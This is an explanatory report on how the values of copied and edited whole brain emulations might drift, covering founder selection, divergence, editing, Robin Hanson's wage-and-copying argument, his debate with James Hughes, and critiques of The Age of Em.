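# Value drift among copied and edited brain emulations

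## What an emulation is and how its values could change

A whole brain emulation, also called an "upload" or an "em", is software that reproduces the workings of one particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one, and the best models so far do not capture everything even a fruit fly does. A small literature on what would happen to human values in a world full of these minds dates from 1994. This report uses "values" broadly, as the economist Robin Hanson did in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), to mean all preferences, desires and moral convictions. Value drift is change in the values of a mind, or of a population of minds, away from those it started with, whether or not anyone chose the change.

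### From brain to software

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, divides brain emulation into three capabilities: scanning a brain, interpreting the scan to build a software model, and running that model.

The scan would probably destroy the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the current practice, in which technicians chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice and works out which cells connect to which. A wiring map leaves out much of how the neurons behave, so researchers also want recordings of living neurons as they fire. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, compares a digital neuron to a formula that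 turns incoming signals into a response. The formula contains adjustable numbers for properties such as how quickly the cell recovers after firing, and researchers use the recordings to set them. A human emulation would be about 86 billion of these formulas feeding into one another, connected to a real or simulated body. Hanson thought that an upload with no connection to the world would probably go mad.

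Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation. If a brain's next state is given by a rule *f*(input, present state), a simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to run on the same rule *f*, give or take a relabelling of the states. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary omits, it would most likely generate a false one. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. This difference matters for values because the arguments about drift concern how a person would respond to circumstances that no diary covers.

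Whole brain emulation assumes that below some level of detail the brain's workings stop mattering to its behaviour, much as a programmer can ignore the currents inside a chip. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists. They also say that to emulate an individual, the software must resemble the original brain more than it resembles any other, and keep most of that person's memories and skills. An emulation could meet this standard and still have somewhat different values from the original person, in which case values would have shifted before anyone made a copy. Most arguments about drift assume that the scan worked.

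Hanson thought people could build an emulation without understanding the mind, and compared it with porting software. A programmer who knows the language a program is written in can move it to a new machine without knowing why the program works. Likewise, someone with a good enough model of each small unit of the brain (a synapse, a cell, a cluster of cells) and a map of the connections could run the whole brain and reproduce the person's behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom treat this as a hypothesis, and add that researchers would need some understanding of what the parts do to know which data to collect and whether the result was right.

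If Hanson's comparison holds, copying a finished emulation takes no more insight than copying a spreadsheet. Its owners could therefore have millions of emulations long before they knew how to alter one with any skill, because redesigning the mind inside it takes a science of the mind that they may not have.

Whether an emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original are separate questions. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, leans towards yes on consciousness and is unsure about identity. The answers would affect how much people should care what happens to emulations and whether anyone should become one. Value drift can be studied without them, because software that acts on preferences will affect the world according to those preferences, whether or not it is conscious.

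### What becomes possible

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, estimates that a new human worker takes nine months of gestation plus close to two or even three decades of growing up. A copy of an emulated lawyer would already be a lawyer when it started running. Computing hardware, money and the law would limit the number of emulations.

Emulations could also have saved states, which are records of a mind at one moment from which anyone with the hardware could start identical copies later. Hanson saw these first as backups against death. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how employers could use them to organise work. An employer could save a worker's state when she is most rested and alert, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is done. Shulman guesses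 that this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour or so.

Deleting an emulation frees its computer for another, so deletion has an economic role that human death does not. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect economic pressure to push towards frequently erasing "obsolete" minds and running more productive ones on the same hardware.

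How fast an emulation runs would depend on how much its operator can spend on hardware. Hanson worked through an example of uploads running about 260 times faster than people, in bodies 7 millimetres tall so that their limbs could keep up. Shulman and Bostrom think that, with enough hardware, emulations are likely to run at least thousands of times faster than people, because computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire. Such large speed-ups depend on future machines, and current simulations run slower than the brain. Schons reports that in 2024 researchers at Fudan University ran a much simplified model of all 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of natural speed, so five minutes of brain time took about ten hours.

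With a saved state, experimenters could put the same adult through a thousand different trainings, something no one can do when raising a child. Shulman describes subjecting thousands or millions of copies to varying methods, testing them all, using the best performers as the template for the next batch and deleting the rest. Hanson had already imagined combining such reruns with the equivalent of psychoactive drugs or even torture. He did not advocate this, but expected that someone somewhere would do it if it worked.

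### Three routes to different values

**Founder selection** changes how common different values are in a population without changing any person's values. Suppose a company scans a hundred people, five of whom would happily work through their own child's birthday. If it makes 10,000 copies of each of the five and ten copies of each of the others, 98 per cent of the copies will be people who would work through the birthday. LessWrong's *Whole Brain Emulation*, a short encyclopedia entry, mentions this route when it predicts that the values of the most-copied uploads could come to dominate. In Hanson's version, the reason is that buyers of copies would favour people willing to work for the least. Founder selection by itself can only spread values that some scanned person already held, though that may not be much of a restriction with several billion people to choose from.

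**Divergence** occurs when copies grow apart because they live through different things. Suppose two copies of a nurse start from the same saved state, and one spends ten years working in a military hospital while the other spends them in a hospice. They may well end up disagreeing about euthanasia. If every copy did the same job instead, all of them might shift in the same direction. Their values would then drift with hardly any divergence, though the cause would still be experience changing an unedited mind.

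Copies might diverge even if they had nearly identical experiences. Sandberg and Bostrom note that noise and chaotic dynamics could make emulations behave differently from one another, since even a network of three neurons can be chaotic. It is less clear how much this would affect values, because people's brains are noisy too and most people's convictions don't change from week to week. Hanson also expects that a member of a million-copy family would try harder to be different, including in their values. He supports this by claiming that identical twins who live together differ more than twins reared apart, but he cites no study. He writes that once copying has selected the most extreme founders, further change can happen only as fast as people's values drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances.

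**Editing** has no such limit in principle. It covers any deliberate change to an emulation's software, from mimicking the effect of a drug to redesigning a part. Suppose a firm reduces an accountant's boredom by editing a thousand copies of her, each slightly differently, and keeps the copy that files the most tax returns. That copy has also stopped missing her sister, a change the firm did not test for.

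Sotala lists removing the neural effects of boredom and fatigue among the advantages open to uploads. Shulman expects that most such alterations would leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill. That is only limited reassurance, because someone who can delete the failed emulations needs only one success. Emulations might also edit themselves. Sotala describes an upload who, to escape the distress of friends dying, installs a delusion that they are still alive, and who may then no longer want to repair the damage.

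In practice the routes would mix. Experience and editing would produce new variants, and copying would determine which of them became common. The routes still need to be considered separately because different evidence and remedies apply to each. Data on how much adults change their minds over a lifetime are relevant to divergence but almost irrelevant to founder selection. A law against editing would not help in the birthday example. Restarting workers from an old saved state would undo any changes they had picked up since, but it would preserve a bad choice of founder.

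### Three clocks

We can measure how fast an emulation's values change per calendar year, per year the emulation lives through, or per round of copying, and the three rates can differ greatly.

Take a mind running at 1,000 times human speed:

1 calendar year × 1,000 = 1,000 years lived.

Suppose that people typically take ten years to undergo some noticeable shift in their politics, and that the emulation changes at the same rate per year lived. It will make the shift in a little under four days of calendar time. To a neighbour with a biological brain this would look like a mental breakdown, even though the emulation had lived through an ordinary decade.

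The word "ordinary" needs care when applied to a span of 1,000 years, because no human has lived that long and nobody knows what a single mind would be like by then. Hanson raises the possibility that uploads would go mad, or slowly lose the ability to learn, after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years. In 1,000 years a biological family would pass through about forty generations, at 25 years each, and every child would partly start afresh.

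Rounds of copying are the closest thing emulations have to generations, and Hanson counts them that way. The count is the length of the chain of copies made from copies, so a million copies from one saved state make one round. If each day's worker becomes the template for the next day's, there are 365 rounds in a year of lived time. If every emulation copies itself once per round, one mind becomes more than a billion after thirty rounds.

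The birthday example shows how much calendar time and years lived can differ. Its population went from 5 per cent to 98 per cent in a single round, before any copy had lived a day. In calendar time, the change took as long as the company needed to pay for the computers.

The best measure of time for studying value drift depends on the question. Biological people sharing a world with emulations would care about drift per calendar year, because their courts and parliaments run on the calendar. Drift per year lived is the better measure for judging whether an emulated mind is less stable than a natural one, and drift per round of copying is better for comparisons with biological evolution.

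### Drift and endorsed change

Value drift isn't bad by definition. Many people are glad to have dropped a prejudice they grew up with. A short topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, says that we may become wiser over time, but that we may also want to keep positions we now value highly. It adds that some people would recoil on learning that their future self had moved to the opposite end of politics.

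An obvious test of a change in values is whether the person endorses it. This works tolerably well for humans, although it is biased because the later self always gives the answer. Editing makes the bias much worse. Shulman and Bostrom point out that designers could probably give a digital mind easily satisfied preferences, along with second-order preferences that approve of them. An edited accountant who says she is happier without her boredom may be telling the truth, but a second edit may also have produced her approval.

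Saved states offer a partial remedy that biological people lack. One could run the earlier self, show her what she became and ask whether she approves. Her answer would not settle the matter either, because a bigot at twenty might be appalled by her tolerant self at fifty, but at least both selves' views could be considered. Founder selection has no obvious subject for this test, because no individual changed and so nobody can endorse or regret the change. The people with the most reason to object are those who were not copied.

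The claim at issue is that the values of emulations would drift much faster than those of biological descendants. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the evolution of upload values "might be very fast indeed", and called the same process slow in ordinary humans. Fast hardware alone would nearly make the claim true per calendar year. It is much less obvious that values would also change faster per year of experience, or per round of copying, than they do between human parents and their children.

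## The economic model: how paid copying selects values

The claim that emulations' values would change fast rests mostly on one economic argument, which Hanson published in 1994 and has defended since. It combines a Darwinian account of where human preferences come from with ordinary supply and demand, and it doesn't require anyone to edit a mind.

### Why human values have not caught up

If children tend to inherit their parents' values, families whose values lead them to raise more surviving children will make up a larger share of each generation. Hanson argues that after enough generations, a species should hold whatever values produce the largest population its technology can support, and the fastest growth as that technology improves.

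He took this from Hansson and Stuart's *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990), which models natural selection acting on preferences in an economy where population adjusts to resources. In the model's equilibrium, everyone has the preferences with the highest biological fitness, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain. People also save as if they cared about later generations' consumption as much as their own.

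Collins (2013) points out in *Natural selection and saving* that people in developed Western countries save well below the rate the model implies, though some Asian countries come closer. Birth rates also fit the model badly. In 1994, Hanson explained Europe's declining populations as a temporary aberration due to rapid recent changes in how people live. That may be right, but human data can't do much to confirm the model if every departure from it counts as a delay, so this step of the argument rests on the logic of inheritance.

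The delay is easy to believe. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, an American religious group that averaged nine children per family for a century. A similar group that began as one person in 100,000 and kept every child as a member would multiply four and a half times per generation. Even if the rest of the population stayed level, the group would need eight generations, or about 200 years, to outnumber everyone else. The conditions that favoured large families could easily have disappeared by then. Children also pick up values from people other than their parents. Hanson replies that families can pass on resistance to outside values too, so he doubts that outside influence could hold off selection for ever. But he thought that, for the time being, the world was changing too fast for Darwinian evolution to keep up.

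### An offer to a lawyer

A copy starts as a trained adult, so copying removes the delay of raising and training a child. The copy also starts with all of the original's values, whereas a child gets some from each parent and some from neighbours. Reproduction is then limited by who will pay for copies and who will try to prevent copying.

Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The original will keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy will start from scratch. She might well agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are far enough above that minimum, the copy could start in debt, borrowing the price of its hardware and repaying the loan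 from its earnings.

Many lawyers would turn the offer down. Those who accept have a reason to keep accepting until the wage drops to their minimum. Hanson's argument requires only a few such lawyers, as long as there are too many to conspire to keep pay high. The wage for contract law should then fall close to the lowest that any of them will accept. Many of the original lawyers lose their work even though the total number of lawyers has risen, and a large fraction of the profession consists of copies of one person. The same would happen more slowly in trades where no emulation is trained, since a copy could borrow to pay for training.

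In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) later put the wage argument into a standard growth model. He found that once machines replace human labour instead of complementing it, the economy could easily grow ten times faster or more, while wages could fall as fast as computer prices do. Both can happen because the number of workers rises faster than the pay of each one falls.

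### A thousand lawyers

An example with made-up numbers shows how this changes values. There are 1,000 emulated lawyers, all equally able and each scanned from a different person. Running one costs $500 a year, including computer rental, and copying is free. Clients spend $100 million a year on emulated legal work whatever the price, so each lawyer earns $100,000 at the start. The lowest yearly pay a lawyer will accept, for itself or for a copy, is $80,000 for 700 of them, $40,000 for 250, $10,000 for 45, and $1,000 for the other five. These minimums average $66,455.

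| Yearly wage | Jobs at that wage | Original lawyers who would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $40,000 | 2,500 | 300 |
| $10,000 | 10,000 | 50 |
| $1,000 | 100,000 | 5 |

Suppose, for simplicity, that only the five make copies. (Anyone else's copies would stop working once the wage fell below their minimum.) At $100,000 a copy earns a hundred times what she would settle for, so the five keep copying themselves until there are 100,000 of them and the wage is $1,000. The other 995 lawyers still exist, perhaps living on savings. The minimum wage lawyers would accept now averages about $1,650 across the whole population and $1,000 among those with jobs. The average has again changed through founder selection, without any lawyer changing her mind.

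Copying the five also copies the rest of their values. If four of them are monarchists and each of the five has the same number of copies, four-fifths of working lawyers will be monarchists, even though monarchism had nothing to do with their success. In a real population, willingness to live on very little would probably correlate with other traits. The people who have it might be more devout, lonelier, or fonder of legal work than most. Nobody knows which, so Hanson's argument gives much better grounds for expecting values to change than for predicting most of the resulting values.

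Equal ability is a simplification. Hanson's wages are per unit of work, so a lawyer who insists on $3,000 but drafts four contracts in the time the others draft one would undercut all five. He also acknowledges that a large family of copies might do badly in creative trades, because its members think alike.

Collusion among the five can keep pay up, but it doesn't keep the other 995 in work. If the five agree to hold the wage just under $10,000, they make about 10,000 copies instead of 100,000. They and their copies still do all the work in the trade, and the average minimum wage across the population still falls to about $7,000.

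Cartels might also be hard to maintain. Hanson expected some families to centralise decisions about copying so that they could charge enough to recover the cost of training, as software firms do. But in a later talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), he suggested that some people might make themselves "open source", letting anyone who pays for the hardware run them with few restrictions. Other workers could then charge only for whatever extra ability they offered.

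### What lenders and competition would favour

In the simplest version, selection is blind. Emulations make copies, and only those that can cover their costs multiply. Lenders can skip most of this trial and error by predicting which copies could repay them. From the same wage, a copy who needs $1,000 to live can repay far more than one who needs $40,000, so a sensible lender would interview the thousand lawyers, find the five and finance them immediately. Hanson expects investors to look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values". If lenders favour founders with pliable values, the resulting population will be cheap to employ, and its values will be more likely than average to change later.

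All this assumes that the emulation decides whether to copy herself. Hanson notes in his 2012 talk that a new copy might instead start with a gift, a loan or an owner, and says that most of his predictions hold in each case. That seems right for wages but is less clear for values, because an owner who doesn't need consent doesn't need founders who think a hard life is worth living, and could copy a resentful lawyer as long as she stayed productive.

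Hanson expects selection over many rounds of copying to favour whatever brings the whole copy lineage the greatest long-term return on its money, whether it spends that money on copies, new skills or rest. People who most enjoy having copies would become numerous for a while and then lose out, because they would spend on copies that don't pay for themselves. People too shy about copying would lose out as well. He therefore expects emulations to give up spending that doesn't raise their productivity enough to justify it, such as holidays that are merely pleasant, but not to become as poor as possible. They would still take a day off if it prevented expensive mistakes.

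Lineages should also become patient. In the mailing-list post *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) reported a result by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley that the investors who prevail under asexual reproduction hardly discount the future, hold beliefs as close to the truth as possible, and value wealth logarithmically, so that each doubling counts the same. By contrast, he thought sexual reproduction in a stable population should lead people to discount by a factor of two per generation. The usual explanation, that a child carries only half of a parent's genes, doesn't apply when the descendant is a copy.

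A lineage that values wealth logarithmically is cautious with it. Suppose a venture has an even chance of tripling the money staked on it or losing all of it. A lineage that stakes everything each time has the highest average wealth, but after ten rounds only one such lineage in 1,024 has anything left. A lineage that stakes a quarter of its wealth each time typically increases that wealth by about 6 per cent per round.

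Individual copies would need almost the opposite attitude. A family of a million can send one member on a job that will probably end in her deletion and hardly notice the loss. Hanson expects selection to favour people who regard this as not much worse than getting too drunk to remember a party. Some people say they already feel that way. In *How safe are uploads*, a LessWrong discussion thread, a commenter called Constant plans to become an upload, run a thousand copies for an hour at a time and then delete all but one. Constant describes the loss as more like forgetting than dying, and expects to get used to it. But Constant has never been a copy facing deletion, so the comment is weak evidence of how one would feel.

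Hanson thinks the wish to have children may be the hardest value to shift. It is also among the values this economy would reward least. A child might bring a fresh outlook, but another adult would too, at far lower cost.

### After the first sorting

In this model, once copies of the few founders with the most extreme values have filled the economy, copying has no more differences to select from until somebody changes. So, as Hanson argues, later change can go no faster than minds alter with age and circumstance.

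The limit is real but looser than it sounds, because selection can act on a few unusual copies even when the average copy barely changes. Suppose that over ten years, one in every 10,000 of the 100,000 working lawyers comes to accept $900, and the rest stay exactly as they were. A survey would find almost perfect stability. But those ten lawyers could undercut everybody else, and copies of them could replace the rest in the next round. In a larger population, an even rarer change could start another round of sorting.

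Hanson distinguishes two limits on the expansion of copies. Copying reaches a values limit when hardly any capable emulation thinks more copies are worth making at the going wage, and a subsistence limit when emulations can't cover their running costs on less. The five lawyers stop at a values limit of $1,000, twice their running cost of $500. Once someone will work for $500, nobody can undercut them by accepting less, so the remaining competition is over productivity.

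Low pay need not mean a miserable life. A blog post at Econlib (2009) objected to Hanson that economics is about value, not matter, and that everyone could have a private simulated utopia if people accepted vivid virtual goods in place of physical ones. This seems right about welfare, at least while simulated palaces are cheap. But cheap virtual goods do less to protect values, because an emulated lawyer who insists on a palace still costs at least slightly more to run than one who doesn't.

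### Whether wages would have to fall

The participants in *How safe are uploads* argued at length about whether copying would push wages down. Constant thought this claim repeated the Luddites' mistake. The population of the United States has grown enormously over two centuries without pushing wages down, Constant argued, because newcomers buy things as well as sell their labour. If babies multiplied the population a hundredfold, the economy would become a hundred times larger, and Constant asked why copies should be different.

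Constant's main opponent answered that babies arrive slowly, so economic growth has had time to outpace population growth. Copies could arrive almost at once, already trained for any job, and an unlimited inflow of them would drive down wages everywhere. The opponent compared this to what happened to draft horses. Demand for hauling rose after the motor vehicle arrived, but a horse's work was no longer worth the expense of keeping it. An article from the World Economic Forum (2015) makes the same reply to economists who say that new industries always absorb displaced workers. It argues that their reasoning applies just as well to horses, which need oats, apples and grooming.

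Constant replied that horses depended on people for most of their feed, whereas people grow their own. But growing food takes land, and the opponent expected rents to rise to whatever the land could earn if it were covered with computers running emulations. People who owned enough land would be fine, but not those who lived by selling their labour.

Constant also compared a box full of emulations to a newly discovered Japan, which ought to make everyone else richer through trade. The opponent said this depended on what the people in the box charged. A rich country with its own land and high wages makes a good trading partner, but millions of workers who will accept a few cents a year would lower the pay of anyone competing with them.

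By the end, Constant and the opponent disagreed mostly about timing. Constant accepted that cheap duplication leads towards a limit set by resources and called that a strong argument, but put off answering it. Constant expected the limit to be a long way off, while the opponent thought emulations would reach it "in the blink of an eye". In the lawyers' example, the outcome depends on whether clients' spending stays at $100 million. It would have to rise to $10 billion for 100,000 lawyers to go on earning $100,000 each. The copies' own spending would supply some of the increase, but computers, electricity and land would have to multiply as well, and factories take longer to build than copies take to make. The opponent's case looks stronger for any period in which copies multiply faster than factories.

 

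Even if Constant were right about wages, the original mix of values would still change. Suppose demand kept pace with copying and every lawyer went on earning $100,000. All 1,000 could then afford copies, and those who copied themselves every week would soon outnumber those who did it once a year. Copying would favor people who are keen on making copies, rather than people who are content with little.

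A more recent version of the horse dispute concerns AI. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that engines were perfect substitutes for horses but that AI is not a perfect substitute for people. A commenter replied that comparative advantage guarantees a person some work but not enough pay to live on. DeLong (2016), in *Must-read*, quotes another defence of human labour, from the economist Dietz Vollrath, that people are social apes and will always pay for one another's company. Both defences are weaker against emulations, which would have human minds and could be good company, although some customers might insist on someone with a body.

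Hanson's argument also depends on human-like labour being worth buying. He assumed in 1994 that emulation would arrive before human-level AI, and said that many of his conclusions might no longer hold once AI became available at a competitive cost. If a program drafted contracts for less than the $500 it costs to run an emulated lawyer, nobody would pay for 100,000 copies of her, and wages would no longer affect whose values spread.

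### Whether law could prevent it

The bioethicist James Hughes called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). The two then argued by email and published the transcript as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007). Hughes mainly objected that Hanson treated low wages and Darwinian selection as facts of nature when governments could change both. Hanson replied that he had described a lightly regulated starting point, as economists usually do, and had not recommended it.

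Hughes proposed minimum wages, limits on working hours, a ban on loyalty drugs and a rule reserving at least 30 per cent of an emulation's processing for its own enrichment. He said societies can create "new selection parameters". Hanson answered that any rule that raised wages a lot would prevent most emulations from existing. Hughes agreed, and compared this with compulsory schooling, which reduced the economic incentive to have children. They disagreed about whether preventing those emulations from existing would be bad. Hanson counts the creation of lives worth living as a moral good, while Hughes holds that only existing people have rights.

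Hanson also said that stopping selection would require a severe limit on the number of copies of each individual, and that raising wages would not be enough. In the lawyer example, if the law licensed 1,000 lawyers in total and let licence holders choose whom to run, clients would still pay $100,000, but the licence holders could hire copies of the five founders and keep the difference between that fee and the copies' wages. If the law instead allowed at most 100 running versions of each person, the wage would settle at $20,000 and the jobs would go to copies of 50 founders instead of five. A stricter limit would preserve more of the original variety.

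Redistribution runs into a similar problem. Hughes wanted to move money from rich to poor, and Hanson asked who the poor would be. Members of the most-copied lineages would individually be the poorest people alive, but their lineages would be among the richest families. The choice matters for values as well as fairness, because paying every copy, rather than every scanned person, would reward lineages for making more copies. The novelist David Brin, commenting on the debate, suggested taxing rapid reproduction, or making the emulations' world complex enough that careful investment in a few offspring would work better.

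Hanson's strongest point was that a legal minimum wage for emulations would be hard to enforce. Suppose hardware for one emulation costs $1 a year and the minimum wage is $100. A business with 10,000 employees would cost its owner $1 million a year. If he secretly staffed it with copies of himself, it would cost $10,000 plus the expense of hiding the computers, and the copies presumably wouldn't complain. To catch him, inspectors might have to check every computer able to run an emulation efficiently. Hanson doubted that regulation could hold wages above ten times their unregulated level. *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, a later post on his blog, adds a concern drawn from history. Enslaving a worker is profitable only when a free worker's wage is well above the cost of keeping a slave, so a high minimum wage could create a motive for slavery.

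Hughes thought better technology would make enforcement cheaper, as automatic cameras do for speeding, and that voters could then decide how much surveillance to accept. But a single country that allowed free copying could undo the efforts of all the others. Hanson concluded that effective wage rules would require global governance, and Hughes agreed on that point.

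## A detailed scenario: Hanson's Age of Em and its critics

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes a whole society of emulations, from the pipes that would cool its cities to the way its residents would swear. Much of the book is about hardware and business, but it also contains his fullest account of what emulations would care about.

### One assumption and many standard results

Hanson assumes that emulations have become cheap and asks what widely accepted results in economics, psychology, computer science and other fields imply for a world with them. When those results don't settle a detail, he picks the most likely or the simplest option. He assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He also skips the transition and describes the society once people are used to it, since settled behaviour is easier to predict. He assumes that present-day practices nobody can explain, such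 as swearing, will continue among emulations.

Hanson's most important assumption about values is that emulations can be edited very little. In a talk also called *The Age of Em*, he treats them as black boxes. An owner can switch one on or off, copy it, erase it, and run it faster or slower, but can't add one person's musical skill to another person's memories of Christmas. The book does allow some "tweaks", small adjustments with limited effects.

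Hanson told Andy Fitch in the interview *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that he hardly ever derives one detail from several others, so readers can reject some details and keep the rest. That is broadly true of *The Age of Em*, though less true of its main numbers.

### A civilisation that lasts two years

The typical emulation in the book runs at 1,000 times human speed, a figure Hanson gets from a trade-off. Fast minds notice signal delays, and at this speed they need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Slower minds can live further apart, but their jobs change during their careers.

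The economy doubles about once a month. One reason is that, by Hanson's estimate, today's factories and machine shops could produce machines equivalent to their own in one to three months. If factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines, a shortage of labour would no longer hold growth back. The other reason is historical. In his talk, Hanson says that the forager economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 1,000 and the industrial economy every 15. Those are jumps of about 250-fold and 67-fold, and another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to somewhere between three weeks and three months. (The book's own range is a week to a month.)

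Hanson expects this era to last a year or two before being replaced by something even stranger, which he doesn't try to describe. If the economy doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in one year and 17 million-fold in two. Ems running at the typical speed would experience 1,000 to 2,000 years in that time.

Most wages would go to copies of very few people. The book puts the number at 1,000, while Hanson says "a few hundred" in the talk. Even with 1,000, employers would choose at most one in seven million people from today's population. This founder selection would be largely over before experience had much time to change anyone.

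### Who would be copied, and how they would live

Hanson guesses what the chosen people would be like by looking at how productive workers differ from others now. He concludes that emulations would tend to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, calm, married and religious, and to like mornings. He compares them with Olympic gold medallists and heads of state. Most would have a subjective age of 50 or more, near the peak of their working ability.

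The first people scanned would also have to accept the destruction of their brains. Companies would begin with workers at the height of their careers, but Hanson told Fitch that they would soon want younger people who could adapt to the new world. He acknowledges that this could mean asking parents to let a company destructively scan a promising child. Parents' ambitions would then help determine which values spread.

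Emulations would work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. Copies that end or retire after one short task, often of about an hour, would do most of the work. Hanson calls these copies spurs. His example is a plumber who remembers twenty years of working two hours a day. Each morning his employer made 1,000 copies of him, each copy did a two-hour job, and only one went on to the next day. The plumber remembers a life of leisure, even though he and his copies spent 2,000 hours plumbing for every 22 hours of anything else.

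Heavy use of spurs would also make values diverge more slowly, though it requires founders with an unusual attitude to ending. The experiences of the 999 plumbers who end each day are lost, so a bad afternoon at work can't make the lineage dislike plumbing unless it happens to the copy that continues.

Hanson still compares a spur's ending to a party that one won't remember, and he expects emulations to accept the comparison because it helps them get along, "not because it's philosophically correct". A spur could also retire at a slower speed instead of ending. Running costs are roughly proportional to speed, so living at 1 per cent of working speed costs about 1 per cent as much. Hanson told Fitch that people object much less to spurs when he mentions this option. However, he thinks emulations would resent slow retirement, because slow minds would have low status and little idea of what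 was going on.

### Back to the values of farmers

The book attributes changes in values less to selection than readers of the 1994 argument might expect. Hanson wrote, in reply to a review by the sociologist Steve Fuller, that most of the changes he considers are due to changes in income per person.

His account starts with the move from foraging to farming. Foragers could mostly do what felt natural, and this was usually roughly right. Farming required property, marriage, steady work and acceptance of inequality, which foragers would have found alien. Farming societies enforced these norms through religion and strong pressure to conform. Over the last few centuries people have become rich enough to resist that pressure. Hanson thinks this explains a drift back towards forager attitudes, including support for democracy, more interest in leisure and art, and smaller families. He calls the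 present a "dreamtime" because he thinks our behaviour is less adaptive than ever.

Emulations on subsistence wages would be poor again, so Hanson expects them to put more value on honour, order, hierarchy, religion and work, and less on sharing, travel, leisure and variety. He expects their attitudes to sex, however, to stay closer to those of foragers.

If poverty made emulations more conservative, higher incomes should make them less so but wouldn't bring back the values of people nobody copied.

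The link between poverty and values is open to doubt. Hanson told Fitch that a farming community's threats lose their force once a person has money to fall back on. An emulation living on subsistence pay would have no such savings. But it would also never go hungry, and if it thinks of deletion as forgetting, it would lack one of farmers' main fears. Its community could still threaten its status or its chance of being copied again, but no one knows whether that would work as well as the threat of starvation.

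The economist Bryan Caplan also disputes the pattern in present-day data. He says income and conservatism are almost uncorrelated, because rich people and rich societies tend to be more liberal on social questions and more conservative on economic ones. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he meant a particular kind of conservatism and had cited studies finding strong correlations between nations' wealth and their cultures. Those correlations fit his theory, but rich countries also differ from poor ones in schooling, family size and the kind of work people do.

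The historian Ian Morris offers a rival explanation, in which each era's values are adapted to that era, especially to its kind of work. In *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems*, Hanson doubts that selection produced modern values such as support for democracy and gender equality, because the industrial era has lasted fewer than a dozen generations and most people today are too rich for there to be much selection through poverty. If Morris is right, low pay alone might not bring farmer values back. Most emulations would have desk jobs in large firms, so values that suit that work could survive the fall in wages.

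### How human they would remain

Hanson expects emulations to remain recognisable as people. They would argue, fall in love and compete for status. Because the brain is so complex, he thinks they are unlikely to lose any large human capacity completely, though they might care less about art, sex or parenting. The most entrenched features should last longest, including those that support social life and those we share with most other mammals.

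He doesn't claim that these people would be typical of humanity. Speaking to Fitch, he compared the likely change to domestication and said humans had already become more docile during the farming era. He expects the trend to continue in larger organisations and thinks emulations would probably be less creative than people today.

Several parts of the scenario limit any drift after employers have chosen their founders. Minds become less flexible with age, so emulations retire after one or a few subjective centuries and younger versions replace them. No worker therefore accumulates changes over the full 1,000 or 2,000 years. The world would also seem stable to emulations, since an economy that doubles every month would take about 83 subjective years to double for a mind running 1,000 times faster than ours.

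Hanson's claim that emulations will stay fairly close to the human range depends mostly on his assumption that nobody can redesign a mind much. If that assumption holds, he hardly needs economics to support the claim. But the human range is wide, and a population drawn from one person in seven million could hold values that no existing community shares, even if each member seemed normal enough in conversation.

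### Would owners choose docile workers?

Caplan, Hanson's colleague, accepted the technology for the sake of argument but attacked Hanson's reasoning. Hanson predicts how emulations would behave by analogy with people today, yet he also expects employers to copy a tiny and very unusual group. Caplan asked why employers wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. Studies of ordinary workers would then be a poor guide to the emulation population.

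Hanson replied that people in the past varied a great deal in how much they worked and obeyed. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week. Workers in rich countries now accept more open ranking at work than most foragers or farmers would have tolerated. We still understand past people by analogy with ourselves, and he thinks we could do the same with emulations. This is a good answer to the claim that the analogies fail altogether, but it is weaker on how extreme the workforce would become, because a nineteenth-century mill owner had to hire whoever lived nearby.

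Caplan also worried that owners would motivate emulations with pain. Hanson thinks threats of pain help only with routine physical work, and points out that nobody gets good work out of today's most productive people by torturing them. In a rejoinder also titled *The Age of Em*, Caplan objected that these people can quit. His counterexample was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit and built a bomb quickly under threat of death. He argued that Nazi and Soviet labour camps were unproductive because their main purpose was to crush enemies.

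One weapons programme can't show that fear achieved more than patriotism or interest in the work would have. Caplan's point about information is stronger. A slave owner who doesn't know what each slave can do will set some quotas too high and punish slaves who couldn't have met them. If he decides to kill everyone below the ninetieth percentile of output, he kills nine slaves in ten. An owner with thousands of copies of one person would know much better what to expect from each.

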